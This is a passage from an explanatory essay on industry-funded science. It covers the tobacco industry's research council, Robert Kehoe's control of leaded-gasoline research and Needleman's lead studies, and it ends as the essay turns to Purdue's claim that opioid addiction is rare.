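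The committee became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Between 1954 and 1999 it awarded 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions. It spent about $317 million, without adjusting for inflation, and its scientists produced at least 6,400 publications, most of them in peer-reviewed journals.

### Distraction research

Much of this money went to what critics call distraction research, in which a company funds sound research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its own product. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* cites as an example the committee's work on hormones and nutrition as possible causes of cancer. When second-hand smoke became the issue, a sister body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, similarly funded work on problems such as dirty air filters. In 1959 Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition,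 hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, but did not list tobacco.

None of these is a silly subject. But by Cornfield's reasoning, a second cause of lung cancer competes with smoking as an explanation only if it is more common among smokers. Suppose that a third of all men carry a virus that triples the risk of lung cancer, and that smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to carry it. Suppose also that, among men without the virus, lung cancer kills 0.1 per 1,000 non-smokers a year and 2.5 per 1,000 heavy smokers. The rates for carriers and non-carriers together are then

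non-smokers: (2/3 × 0.1) + (1/3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.17

heavy smokers: (2/3 × 2.5) + (1/3 × 7.5) ≈ 4.17

These are the rates that Doll and colleagues found among British doctors. The imaginary virus accounts for two in five deaths in both groups, and heavy smokers still die at 25 times the rate of non-smokers. A company that had paid for the discovery of such a virus could truthfully announce that the virus caused 40 percent of lung cancer deaths. Many smokers would take that as good news about cigarettes, although the discovery would not make cigarettes any less dangerous.

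Because the definition depends on the sponsor's purpose, the same study of hormones could be distraction research if a cigarette company funded it and ordinary science if a government did. Readers cannot tell which it was from the project titles.

People inside the industry thought very little of the programme concerned smoking itself. In a private 1958 document quoted by Tobacco Tactics, Liggett and Myers, a cigarette maker that had not joined the others in founding the committee, complained that the board was supporting, "almost without exception", projects with no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett might be expected to criticise its competitors' programme, but in 1963 Covington and Burling, a law firm associated with the industry, also privately described most of the research as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature".

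McAllister's figures allow a rough check of how much of the council's money went to research on smoking. The most direct tests made animals breathe cigarette smoke. From about 1970 to 1981 the council paid Microbiological Associates, a commercial laboratory in Maryland, nearly $12 million to run such tests on mice, just under 4 percent of the $317 million. The share spent on all smoking research was higher, because some ordinary grants also paid for work on smoke or nicotine, but these figures do not show how much higher.

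The mouse experiments count in the council's favour. Their purpose was to find an animal that would develop the human kind of lung cancer from inhaled smoke, a result that would have been very awkward for the sponsors. The council would be unlikely to have spent $12 million on them if it had wanted only a distraction. It arranged this work by contract because it was too large and too long for a normal grant. In 1977 Robert Heimann, president of American Tobacco, objected that the shift to contracts "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity". He wanted the council to return to grants, with independent scientists in control. The council's chairman replied that the advisory board scrutinised and voted on every contract, as it did with grants.

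The method Heimann preferred produced few direct tests of cigarettes, however high-minded his complaint sounds. Dr Endicott of the National Institutes of Health had explained why in 1968, when he told a meeting with the cigarette makers that his agency received few proposals that were "right on target" in smoking and health. To get a specific answer, he said, it worked better to pick the right scientist and negotiate a contract. Scientists who apply for grants propose whatever interests them, and in the 1960s that was often basic biology. A council that waits for applications can therefore end up with a diffuse programme even if nobody steers it away from cigarettes, so a diffuse programme is weak evidence of bad faith by itself. The private documents are better evidence, because they show that people in the industry knew about the problem by 1958 and 1963.

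### The special projects

From 1966 to 1990 the council also handled money for "special projects", which the companies' lawyers chose. According to the Justice Department's proposed findings for the trial (2003), lawyers recommended the projects, the companies approved them, and lawyers then administered the work. The court largely accepted the government's account. Kessler treated the special projects as research that executives and lawyers directed, and considered them alongside the preparation of witnesses and the special accounts that the lawyers used to pay scientists.

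Lawyers wanted a research budget because a smoker who sued a cigarette company would bring medical experts, and the company needed its own. In a passage that Discover's *Seven Days to Go* quotes, Kessler wrote that the industry's lawyers had supported witnesses with grants, "paid them enormous fees, and often hid the relationship". The lawyers often funded scientists for their opinions on smoking, whereas nobody had asked the advisory board's grantees for theirs.

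Both kinds of money passed through the same council, so an outsider could easily confuse work that lawyers had picked with work that the board had approved by secret ballot. The defence's total of $317 million excludes the special projects.

### What the industry said in public and in private

The council's spending was itself good publicity, and Little was citing it by April 1960, when he spoke to a cancer association in Rochester, New York. The published version of the talk, *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory* (Little, 1960), begins with the roughly $3.5 million in grants that he and the board had placed with independent scientists over six years. Three years earlier, Britain's Medical Research Council had described the relationship between smoking and lung cancer as one of direct cause and effect, but Little still called it a theory in his title.

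His successors kept to the same line. Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *The Boy Who Cried Vape* (2024) quotes Sheldon Sommers, the council's scientific director in 1982, who told a congressional subcommittee that lung cancer "remains a biological mystery". Set out by date, the public and private statements look like this:

| Year | Audience | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Public | The Frank Statement: there is "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" |
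| 1958 | Private | Liggett and Myers: repeating "not proven" has "thoroughly discredited" the committee |
| 1960 | Public | Little: the committee has given independent scientists about $3.5 million |
| 1963 | Private | Covington and Burling: most of the research was not meant "to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory" |
| 1969 | Private | A Brown and Williamson executive: "Doubt is our product" |
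| 1972 | Private | Panzer: the industry has followed "a holding strategy" for nearly twenty years |
| 1982 | Public | Sommers: lung cancer "remains a biological mystery" |

The 1969 memo is the most famous of these documents, and people often read too much into it. It proposed a publicity campaign for one company, Brown and Williamson. After the phrase "Doubt is our product," its author explains that doubt is the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and a way to establish a controversy. He put "body of fact" in quotation marks, so the memo does not prove that he believed the evidence. But he recommended doubt for its effect in the market, without considering whether it was justified, which is very close to the definition of manufactured doubt.

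The private statements come from different people at different firms, and some of them are complaints about the committee rather than confessions. But it is hard to explain innocently why the industry's public position changed so little between 1954 and 1982. During that time, the cohort studies reported their results, the Surgeon General's committee published its report, and researchers found that smokers who quit had lower death rates. A member of Congress who heard that lung cancer was a mystery would naturally take it to mean that scientists did not know what caused it, although Sommers could have defended his sentence as a remark about mechanism, since nobody in 1982 could trace every step from smoke to tumour.

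### A fair reading of the literature

One study suggests that the committee was not entirely a sham. In *Public Relations, Science, and Tobacco Harm*, Forster, Bowden and colleagues assessed how the committee reviewed the published epidemiology on tobacco and health between 1954 and 1964. They used techniques from health services research, a field that studies how well medical care and its evidence base work, and concluded that the operation was "reasonably comprehensive, responsive, and unbiased".

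This finding deserves to be taken seriously because it contradicts the common description of the committee as a mere front. However, it concerns how the committee read other people's studies, and the committee could have read them well even if its publicists misled the public. If Forster and colleagues are right, the industry's public position looks worse in one respect, because the companies could not plead that their own organisation had given them a distorted picture of the evidence.

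### Judge Kessler's findings and the end of the council

The US government sued the cigarette companies in September 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress wrote to fight organised crime. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury and issued a 1,742-page opinion in August 2006. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reported that she found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken the law.

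Tobacco Tactics quotes Judge Gladys Kessler's description of the research committee as "a sophisticated public relations vehicle" that used the premise of independent research to deny the harms of smoking and reassure the public. She found that the companies had recognised the growing evidence internally before 1964 and had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny and distort it. In a summary finding, which Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) reproduces, she wrote that over about fifty years they "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research" and destroyed documents. She noted that different companies had done different things at different times, and she found fraud in most but not all of the areas the government had alleged. An appeals court upheld part of the decision and set aside part in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010,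 according to the Justice Department's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

Kessler's judgment is fairly easy to reconcile with the finding of Forster and colleagues, who were judging one activity over ten years. She was judging a whole enterprise over half a century, including what the companies told the public.

The council had closed by the time Kessler ruled. The cigarette companies agreed to dissolve it when they settled a lawsuit by the state of Minnesota in May 1998, and it filed its dissolution papers on 6 November. The Master Settlement Agreement, which the companies signed later that year with a larger group of states, also required them to dissolve the council, along with the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. The council paid out the last of its grants by March 1999. Kessler went further and forbade the companies to recreate the form or function of these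 bodies, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes.

### Why good science did not get in the way

The defence had several arguments in favour of the council's science. McAllister counted the journals that had published the papers in the council's 1995 annual report, and the most frequent included *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Some grantees published results linking smoking with disease or addiction, and the Surgeon General cited research the council had funded. When Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed the grantees for a study published in 1991, most said that smoking causes lung cancer.

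Paying hundreds of scientists who thought cigarettes killed people could still serve a campaign of doubt, partly because the companies seldom needed the scientists' opinions. A biochemist with a grant to study how cells make proteins would publish a paper about proteins. She might firmly believe that cigarettes cause cancer, but readers could not tell this from the paper. The companies could then cite the grant, the university and the money as proof that serious people were still looking for the answer.

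It is a mistake to treat ongoing research as evidence that scientists don't know whether a claim is true. Scientists kept studying how smoking causes cancer long after they had accepted that it does. The National Cancer Institute was funding its own smoke inhalation experiments in the 1970s, years after the Surgeon General had named smoking as a cause of lung cancer, and nobody took those contracts as a sign that the government had begun to doubt the link. The council's grants seemed to signal doubt only because its sponsors kept saying the matter was unsettled.

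Good science also served this purpose better than bad science would have. John Hill had wanted to use scientists' reputation for disinterestedness, which hacks did not have. A board that openly rejected good applications, or punished grantees for unwelcome results, would soon have lost the distinguished members whose names made the programme convincing. An occasional paper against cigarettes did much less harm than losing them would have, and the companies even used such papers in court as evidence that the council was independent.

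Cigarette companies could complain, with some justification, that critics would fault any research they funded, dismissing work on hormones as a distraction and suspecting interference in work on smoking. But the companies could have kept the grants and stopped claiming that the question was open. In 1954 they had told smokers, in a statement printed in 448 newspapers, that the authorities did not agree, but by the time of the 1991 survey most of the authorities they were funding did agree. They could have named in advance the result that would change their minds, or asked the advisory board for its view of the evidence every few years and published the answer as widely as the 1954 statement.

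## The Kehoe paradigm and the burden of proof on lead

In 1925 Robert Kehoe, a young physician who advised the makers of leaded gasoline, told a federal conference on their behalf that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, distribution of the fuel would "be discontinued from that moment". Nriagu (1998) reprints the speech in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*. The promise was stronger than any in the Frank Statement, but for the next forty years the industry paid for most of the research that might have shown such a danger, and Kehoe directed most of it. The Kehoe paradigm is the rule that a product stays on sale until somebody proves harm, applied where the product's maker produces most of the data.

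### The Bayway deaths and the 1925 conference

General Motors researchers found in December 1921 that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of gasoline stopped engines from knocking. Within a year, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, traced the official response through government files. One official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use of the fuel should show whether it was dangerous. He preferred to rely on industry for data. Before the fuel went on sale in February 1923, the Surgeon General asked the companies what they knew. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that they had considered the question very seriously but had no experimental data.

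General Motors then paid the US Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The contract of September 1923 left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, a new joint venture that sold the additive, asked for and got a right of approval.

In the last week of October 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe poisoning. Only 49 people worked in the section that made the lead additive. Reporters soon learned of earlier deaths at a General Motors site in Dayton, Ohio, and at a DuPont plant that workers called the House of the Butterflies, because poisoned men snatched at insects that were not there. In 1925, a labour campaigner counted 11 deaths, while the figures in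 *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) add up to 19.

The Bureau of Mines released its findings the day after the fifth Bayway death, and called the danger to the public from lead in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading American authority on lead poisoning, was among the critics of the work. The investigators had kept the animals' cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up, as it would in a street. New York City and Philadelphia banned the fuel anyway. Early in 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial that reported "complete safety" for the public. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee and was also a consultant to Ethyl, which readers were not told. In Rosner (2026), in *Manipulating Science Manipulating Us*, one of the historians who exposed this recalls that the journal apologised sixty years later.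 He compares it with an unsigned 1977 commentary on cosmetic talc by a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2026. (Rosner testifies for plaintiffs in lead and asbestos lawsuits.)

The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called the conference for 20 May 1925 and opened it by saying that no federal law would let him control the additive even if it proved harmful. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the discovery an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had predicted that lead poisoning would develop so insidiously that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the government noticed. The medical director of a New York hospital had treated 39 Bayway workers, some of whom had lead in their stools but no symptoms he could find. He wanted the fuel off the market until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

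Most of the public health officials did not go that far. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, said that nothing in statistics from the large cities would justify a ban. Some experts who defended the fuel had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who had studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote nine days before the conference that he was "convinced that there is some hazard", and asked the recipient to keep this confidential.

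### What seven months of study could show

Ethyl suspended sales, and the conference asked for a publicly funded committee of independent experts. The committee had 252 men examined in Dayton and Cincinnati. Of these, 77 drove cars on leaded gasoline and 57 worked in garages or filling stations that handled it. The controls were 36 drivers and 21 garage workers who used unleaded fuel. Another 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust. Some of the men had damaged red blood cells, but the investigators saw no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning among those who worked with the fuel. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban.

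Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary exposure would visibly poison one person in a hundred within two years. The chance that none of the 134 men around leaded gasoline would show it is

0.99¹³⁴ ≈ 0.26.

A study of this size would miss a hazard that poisoned one percent of the population about one time in four. If the true rate were one in a thousand, the study would miss it almost nine times in ten. Finding no cases among 134 men is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a rate as high as 2.2 percent, or more than two million people in the United States in 1926. Because the subjects were working men who had used the fuel for two years at most, the study provided almost no evidence about children or about damage that took ten years to appear.

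A study that finds no harm is evidence of safety only to the extent that it was likely to detect harm if there was any. The committee understood this and warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease "of a less obvious character". It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the investigation. Newspapers and trade spokesmen nevertheless treated the report as a finding of safety.

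The committee's figures for street exposure were also weak. They relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which 70 percent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine and half of the rest ended up in the oil, so only 15 percent would reach the air. But the engine had run for just 1,000 hours, and deposits cannot build up forever. If all the lead eventually left through the exhaust, the public would breathe nearly seven times as much as the test implied. One committee member used the test figures to estimate that traffic would add 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. By the 1960s the level in American cities was above 1 microgram, more than fifty times the estimate, though growth in traffic accounts for part of the difference.

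### One laboratory

Congress never paid for the follow-up. Kehoe argued that because the committee had seen no immediate danger, "the industry most concerned" should pay for it, under Public Health Service supervision, and the Service agreed. Sales resumed in 1926.

Charles Kettering, the head of research at General Motors, had hired Kehoe in 1924 to look into the poisonings at Dayton. Kehoe later served simultaneously as director of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, professor of industrial medicine there, and medical director of Ethyl. The lead industry built and equipped the laboratory, financed most of his research, and paid all of his salary except one dollar a year, which came from the university. In a letter to the university's president, Kehoe called the laboratory "the only source of new information on this subject" and said that its conclusions shaped the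 views of health officials at home and abroad.

Nobody else did the work because there was little other money for it, and researchers who found something unwelcome could face trouble. Randolph Byers, a paediatric neurologist, reported in 1943 that children who had survived lead poisoning did badly at school. He later said that the Lead Industries Association had threatened him with a million-dollar lawsuit (cited in Needleman, 1992, *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*). But companies mostly did not need to suppress rival studies, because the government had decided in 1926 not to pay for any.

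### The paradigm as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for leaving the fuel on sale looks like this:

1. The authorities should act against a product only when someone has demonstrated that it harms people.
2. Nobody has demonstrated that leaded gasoline harms people at ordinary exposures.
3. So the authorities should not act.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The claim that nobody had demonstrated harm was fair in 1926, and even in the early 1970s few published studies contradicted it. But it meant little while hardly anyone outside the industry was looking for harm. A regulator who heard it in 1950 would naturally have assumed that independent scientists had searched for 25 years and found none.

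The demand for demonstrated harm treats withdrawing a harmless fuel as a much worse error than selling a harmful one. Biddle and Leuschner call this kind of judgement about errors inductive risk. Alan Loeb, the historian who named the "Kehoe rule", pointed out that either outcome suited Ethyl. The company had been right to sell leaded gasoline if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the risk during the long time it took to prove it. Nriagu adds that the promise to stop had no legal force, and that nobody had defined what would count as showing a hazard.

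A rule like this can work reasonably well when the people looking for harm are independent and funded. Here, Ethyl was paying for the search and would lose its product if anyone demonstrated harm. That conflict of interest could cause delay even if nobody at the company was dishonest.

### "Normal" lead and the threshold

Kehoe argued from the lack of evidence of harm, but he also claimed to have positive evidence of safety. Kovarik sums up this claim in four theses: absorbing lead is natural, the body can cope with it, lead is harmless below a certain threshold, and the public's exposure is far below that threshold.

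To support these, Kehoe had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months and sometimes years. He found that they generally reached a balance, in which they excreted as much lead as they took in. He set the threshold for poisoning at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre (a tenth of a litre) of blood, and judged air with about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre to be safe. The balance experiments were serious physiology, but they measured only how lead moves through the body. A person can excrete as much lead as they take in and still have enough in the brain to do damage. The threshold marked the point at which a doctor could recognise illness in an adult, so it could not rule out effects that a doctor would miss.

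Kehoe called lead natural because he found it in everybody, including people he took to be unexposed. Needleman (1998) describes these people in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. The first were workers in the Dayton plant who did not handle the additive. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated them, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. He also found lead in the pottery they cooked in and ate from, but he did not think this mattered.

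A control group that has also been exposed can hide an effect. In a hypothetical example, 2 percent of people with no lead in their blood have a nerve complaint, and each 10 units of blood lead raises that rate by 2 percentage points.

| Group (invented figures) | Blood lead | Share with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Men who handle the additive | 50 | 12% |
| Other men in the same plant | 40 | 10% |
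| City residents | 20 | 6% |
| People with no exposure | 0 | 2% |

A researcher who compares 100 handlers with 100 of their workmates can expect about 12 cases among the handlers and 10 among the workmates, and will reasonably attribute the difference to chance. If the controls were 100 unexposed people, they would have about 2 cases. Using workmates as controls will also lead the researcher to conclude that 40 units is normal. City residents, at 20 units, will then seem to be below normal, although lead has tripled their risk.

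### Patterson's clean room

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while working out the age of the earth from the lead in meteorites. Stray lead from the air, the water and his own hair kept contaminating his samples, so he built a laboratory with filtered air and purified chemicals. Once he could measure very small amounts reliably, he saw that other laboratories had been unknowingly contaminating their samples with lead, which made it seem to be everywhere.

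In "Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man" (1965), Patterson argued that Kehoe's word "normal" confused typical lead levels, the levels most people had at the time, with natural levels, those they would have had if nobody had mined or smelted lead. He estimated from geochemical data that the typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. He estimated the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with more than 1 in cities, a 2,000-fold rise. He later confirmed his broad findings with evidence from ancient mummies, deep-sea tuna and Greenland ice cores.

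The journal sent the paper to Kehoe for review. He called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publication so that everyone could see the faults. He also argued, reasonably, that humans have changed their exposure to many minerals and may have adapted. Patterson answered that a few thousand years is far too short a time to adapt.

Patterson had measured lead, not illness, and a level 100 times the natural one is not automatically harmful. His claim that Americans were suffering "severe chronic lead insult" therefore went beyond his data. Even Needleman, who admired him, calls a later version of the inference only semi-scientific. What Patterson did destroy was Kehoe's reason for thinking that typical levels were safe. (It was a poor reason anyway, since arsenic in well water can be perfectly natural.)

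In a letter written in 1992, decades after the events, Patterson said that visitors from Ethyl had offered him research money for results that would favour the company. By his account, after he refused, he lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and some trustees tried to have him dismissed.

### The 1966 hearings

In June 1966 both men testified, a week apart, before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. The Surgeon General had just told the senators that low doses of lead might harm children and pregnant women. Kehoe disagreed. When Muskie asked whether medical opinion held that lead was harmless below the level of poisoning, Kehoe conceded that few people would be as certain as he was. Asked whether he was certain, he answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

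Kehoe also testified that the lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen in thirty years despite the growth in traffic, which he credited to cleaner coal. Needleman gives another possible explanation. A larger share of the early samples came from industrial sites, where the air was dirtier, so the average could have fallen even if the air on every street was getting worse. Patterson pointed to figures from the National Air Sampling Network that showed lead rising in the same city.

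He also reported that people in American cities had about 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 for people outside cities, and said that food did not explain the gap. Kehoe expected poisoning at about 0.8, less than five times the city level, which was already about 100 times the natural level by Patterson's estimate. Patterson later drew this comparison as three human outlines filled with dots. Historian Christian Warren, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *50 years ago*, describes a single dot for primitive man, while the modern American and the poisoned patient are both grey with dots and look almost the same.

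The industry's influence outlasted the hearings. When the National Academy of Sciences reviewed airborne lead for the government in the early 1970s, it named Kehoe as a consultant and asked employees of DuPont and Ethyl to write parts of the draft, but left Patterson out. In its 1972 report, the Academy stated that no conclusive data linked air lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre to lead in people's blood.

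### Needleman's tooth study

Patterson had shown that Americans carried unnatural amounts of lead. Epidemiologists still had to determine whether those amounts did any harm, which was difficult because blood mainly reflects recent exposure. A seven-year-old who swallowed lead dust as a toddler may have an ordinary blood lead level by the time of testing. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, measured lead in baby teeth instead, because teeth store lead and children lose them anyway.

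He and his colleagues collected teeth from schoolchildren in the Boston area and published the results as *Deficits in psychologic and classroom performance of children* (1979). They gave psychological tests to 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low tooth lead, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead children did significantly worse on a standard intelligence test, measures of speech processing and a test of attention. The average gap in IQ was a little over 4 points, according to Valley News. None of the 39 other variables the researchers examined could explain the differences.

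Comparing the two extremes makes an effect easier to detect but reveals little about the children in between. To include them, the researchers had teachers rate the behaviour of all 2,146 children whose teeth they had analysed. Problem behaviour became more frequent as tooth lead rose, the same dose-response pattern that had been such strong evidence against cigarettes.

A doctor could not see a loss of four IQ points in a single child, but an average loss of that size across a population could nearly double the number of children who need special help. IQ scores roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the average drops to 96 and the curve keeps its shape, the share of children below 70 rises from about 2.3 percent to 4.2 percent. Kehoe's yes-or-no definition of lead poisoning would not include these additional children.

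The study was still observational. Ronald Fisher would probably have asked whether slower children put more dust and paint in their mouths, so that low ability caused high lead exposure. The toxicologist Deborah Rice studied the effects of lead on behaviour in monkeys. This objection does not apply to such experiments because the experimenter sets the dose.

### The charges against Needleman

About six months after publication, a lead industry research organisation asked Needleman for his original data. He refused because he expected its technicians to distort the data, though he says he shared them with other scientists. His distrust was understandable, but refusing put him in the awkward position of asking the government to regulate companies based on results those companies could not check.

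The psychologist Claire Ernhart published a critique in 1981 and later received funding from the same organisation. The Environmental Protection Agency's advisers reviewed the objections and asked for reanalyses, which confirmed the link between tooth lead and lower IQ. In 1990 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, spent two days with Needleman's printouts as expert witnesses for the defence in a pollution lawsuit. They wrote a report accusing him of unscientific conduct. A lawyer whose firm had represented Ethyl and DuPont sent it to the National Institutes of Health, which told the University of Pittsburgh to investigate.

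Needleman lists three main criticisms of his work: that he had not controlled properly for confounders, that he had chosen his subjects in a biased way, and that he had run so many tests that some would come out positive by chance. Scientists normally raise such questions about observational studies and argue about them in journals. Ernhart, for example, complained that Needleman had not adjusted for age. He replied that the intelligence test already adjusts for age, and she made the reasonable technical point that this is not always enough. But her own 1981 paper had not adjusted for age either. On the choice of subjects, Needleman produced the computer instruction that had excluded children by fixed criteria, such as a head injury. The instruction appeared 24 times in the printouts his critics had examined.

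The university wanted to hear the case in private. Needleman feared a closed hearing more than embarrassment, so he sought a public one through the faculty and a federal court. At the hearing in April 1992, Scarr said that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct. The next month, the board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. A separate federal inquiry ended in 1994. Education Week (1994) reported that the investigators found errors in the published accounts and said Needleman had misrepresented his work in several articles, but that they too cleared him of scientific misconduct.

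Scarr and Ernhart have described themselves as whistleblowers with a duty to report what they saw, and they may well have believed it. The errors were also real. But by Needleman's count, other researchers had already replicated his findings more than a dozen times, so even a guilty verdict would have changed little about what was known about lead, although it would have mattered a great deal to anyone thinking of entering the field. Needleman told Goodman, in *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds*, that he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

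### What happened to blood lead

The withdrawal of leaded gasoline amounted to a nationwide test of Kehoe's ideas. Between 1970 and 1986, the lead content of American gasoline fell by more than 98 percent. According to Kovarik, the average blood lead of children under six fell 78 percent, from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

Removing lead from gasoline does not explain the whole fall, because the government also acted against lead in house paint, plumbing and food cans. But if the typical level had been natural, as Kehoe told the Senate, it could not have fallen by three-quarters when industry changed its products. It took studies like Needleman's to show that the old levels did harm, because the fall alone does not prove it. As those studies accumulated, officials lowered the level at which they considered a child poisoned from 40 in 1972 to 10 in the early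 1990s, which was below the average for American toddlers in the mid-1970s.

*Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a systematic review from 2022, describes the effects of leaded fuel as a global pandemic and states that no level of lead is safe. NIEHS's *Keystone lecturer tells story of lead poisoning research* (2025), an account of a lecture by Bruce Lanphear, who studies lead poisoning, states more carefully that nobody has identified a safe level in children. Failing to find a safe dose doesn't prove that every trace does damage, just as failing to find harm in 134 men didn't prove that leaded fuel was safe.

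### The best case for Kehoe

Kehoe's defenders have several good arguments. He spent decades measuring lead in blood, air and food when hardly anyone else did. He told the 1925 conference that the aim was to prevent sickness among the workers rather than to treat it, and the additive plants did become safer. His opponents had little evidence about the public, and asking for data before accepting an alarming claim is good scientific practice. If the conference had banned the fuel based on Henderson's predictions, the ban would have been right, but partly by luck.

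The instruments of the day also limited what Kehoe could know. *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, a 2022 study, notes that researchers could not widely measure small quantities of lead until the late 1960s and early 1970s. If laboratory contamination adds lead to every blood sample, an honest scientist will conclude that everybody has lead in their blood. Kehoe largely fits the description in Howard's (2011) review of *The Polluters*, which finds that many of the people who enabled early chemical pollution were intelligent, often well-meaning experts who thought they knew best how to manage it.

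It is therefore not clear that Kehoe was manufacturing doubt. He mostly offered certainty, and nothing in his record matches the tobacco memos, in which people recommended doubt for its effect on the public. The better criticism is that he stopped acting as if he wanted data. By 1966 he had Patterson's paper, the Surgeon General's warning and rival air measurements from his own city, and he treated none of them as a reason to re-examine the question. He also did not say what result would count as the demonstration he had promised in 1925 to respect.

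### Precaution and what it costs

Henderson proposed the opposite rule, that nobody should introduce a substance like tetraethyl lead until someone had proved it harmless. Taken literally, this rule is impossible to satisfy because, as J. F. Cole pointed out in 1975 while defending leaded gasoline, one can never be certain that any substance is absolutely safe. Hayhurst had made a similar point privately in 1925, writing that such arguments would also condemn gasoline itself and a thousand other hazards of modern life.

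A more workable form of precaution compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the fuel is harmful, H the cost of the harm if it is, and C the cost of doing without the fuel. Withdrawing it is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

In 1996 the World Bank estimated that the health savings from removing lead were worth more than ten times the cost of switching. C ÷ H is then less than one-tenth, so a ten percent chance of harm would have been enough to justify action. This calculation uses hindsight, and refiners in 1925 had fewer options than refiners in 1996. Still, it shows how extreme the Kehoe paradigm is, since the paradigm requires a probability of harm close to 100 percent whatever the costs.

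The companies made C look larger than it was. Their spokesmen told the 1925 conference that there was no practical substitute for lead. But Kovarik found that General Motors had been studying ethyl alcohol as an anti-knock fuel since 1916, and that four months after the conference Howard privately described blends with benzene as equal or superior to leaded gasoline. Benzene causes leukaemia, so precaution could also have done harm if a ban on lead had pushed refiners towards benzene instead of alcohol, which would have been safer.

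When the US government finally acted, it did so by changing the burden of proof. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on lead in 1972, on the reasoning that the Clean Air Act did not require irrefutable evidence of harm. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, a first-hand account, recalls that there were few published studies to support the proposal and that scientists were reluctant to back it in public. Ethyl sued and at first won, but in 1976 the full appeals court held that the law was precautionary and that the agency did not need proof of actual harm. Needleman published his tooth study three years later. (Carmakers had a reason of their own to want unleaded fuel, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to new cars.)

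The 1926 committee had suggested a course between Kehoe's rule and Henderson's, allowing the fuel for the time being while continuing to study it with public money. One can defend allowing sales given what was known then, but it is much harder to defend letting Ethyl pay for the follow-up, which would have cost the government very little compared with what was at stake. Independent researchers might not have found the effect on children's IQ in the 1930s, but they could have measured lead in city air and used controls who did not work in a lead plant.

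## Purdue's claim that under one percent of patients become addicted

Purdue Pharma told doctors that research had shown the danger of opioids to be tiny. From 1997 at the latest, its promotional pieces said that "less than 1 percent of patients taking opioids actually become addicted", as Egilman, Collins and colleagues document in a study of OxyContin's marketing. (Egilman and Collins have both consulted for patients in opioid lawsuits.) Purdue mostly promoted unwarranted confidence, while cigarette companies promoted doubt by telling smokers that scientists had not yet settled whether cigarettes were dangerous. Kehoe had used both tactics with lead.

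Doubt about a reported danger delays action by leading people to wait for better evidence, while confidence that the risk is small delays it by keeping them from looking. A doctor who believes that the risk is under one percent has little reason to watch for addiction, and will naturally look for another explanation when a patient shows signs of it. No one is keen to pay for a study to measure a rate that journals already seem to report. This was especially unfortunate with OxyContin, because such a study would have taken only a few years.

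Doctors distinguish addiction from physical dependence, and a patient can be dependent without being addicted. People with an addiction keep taking a drug compulsively even though it harms them. In physical dependence, the body has adapted to the drug, so stopping suddenly causes withdrawal symptoms such as restlessness and insomnia.

### Where the figure came from

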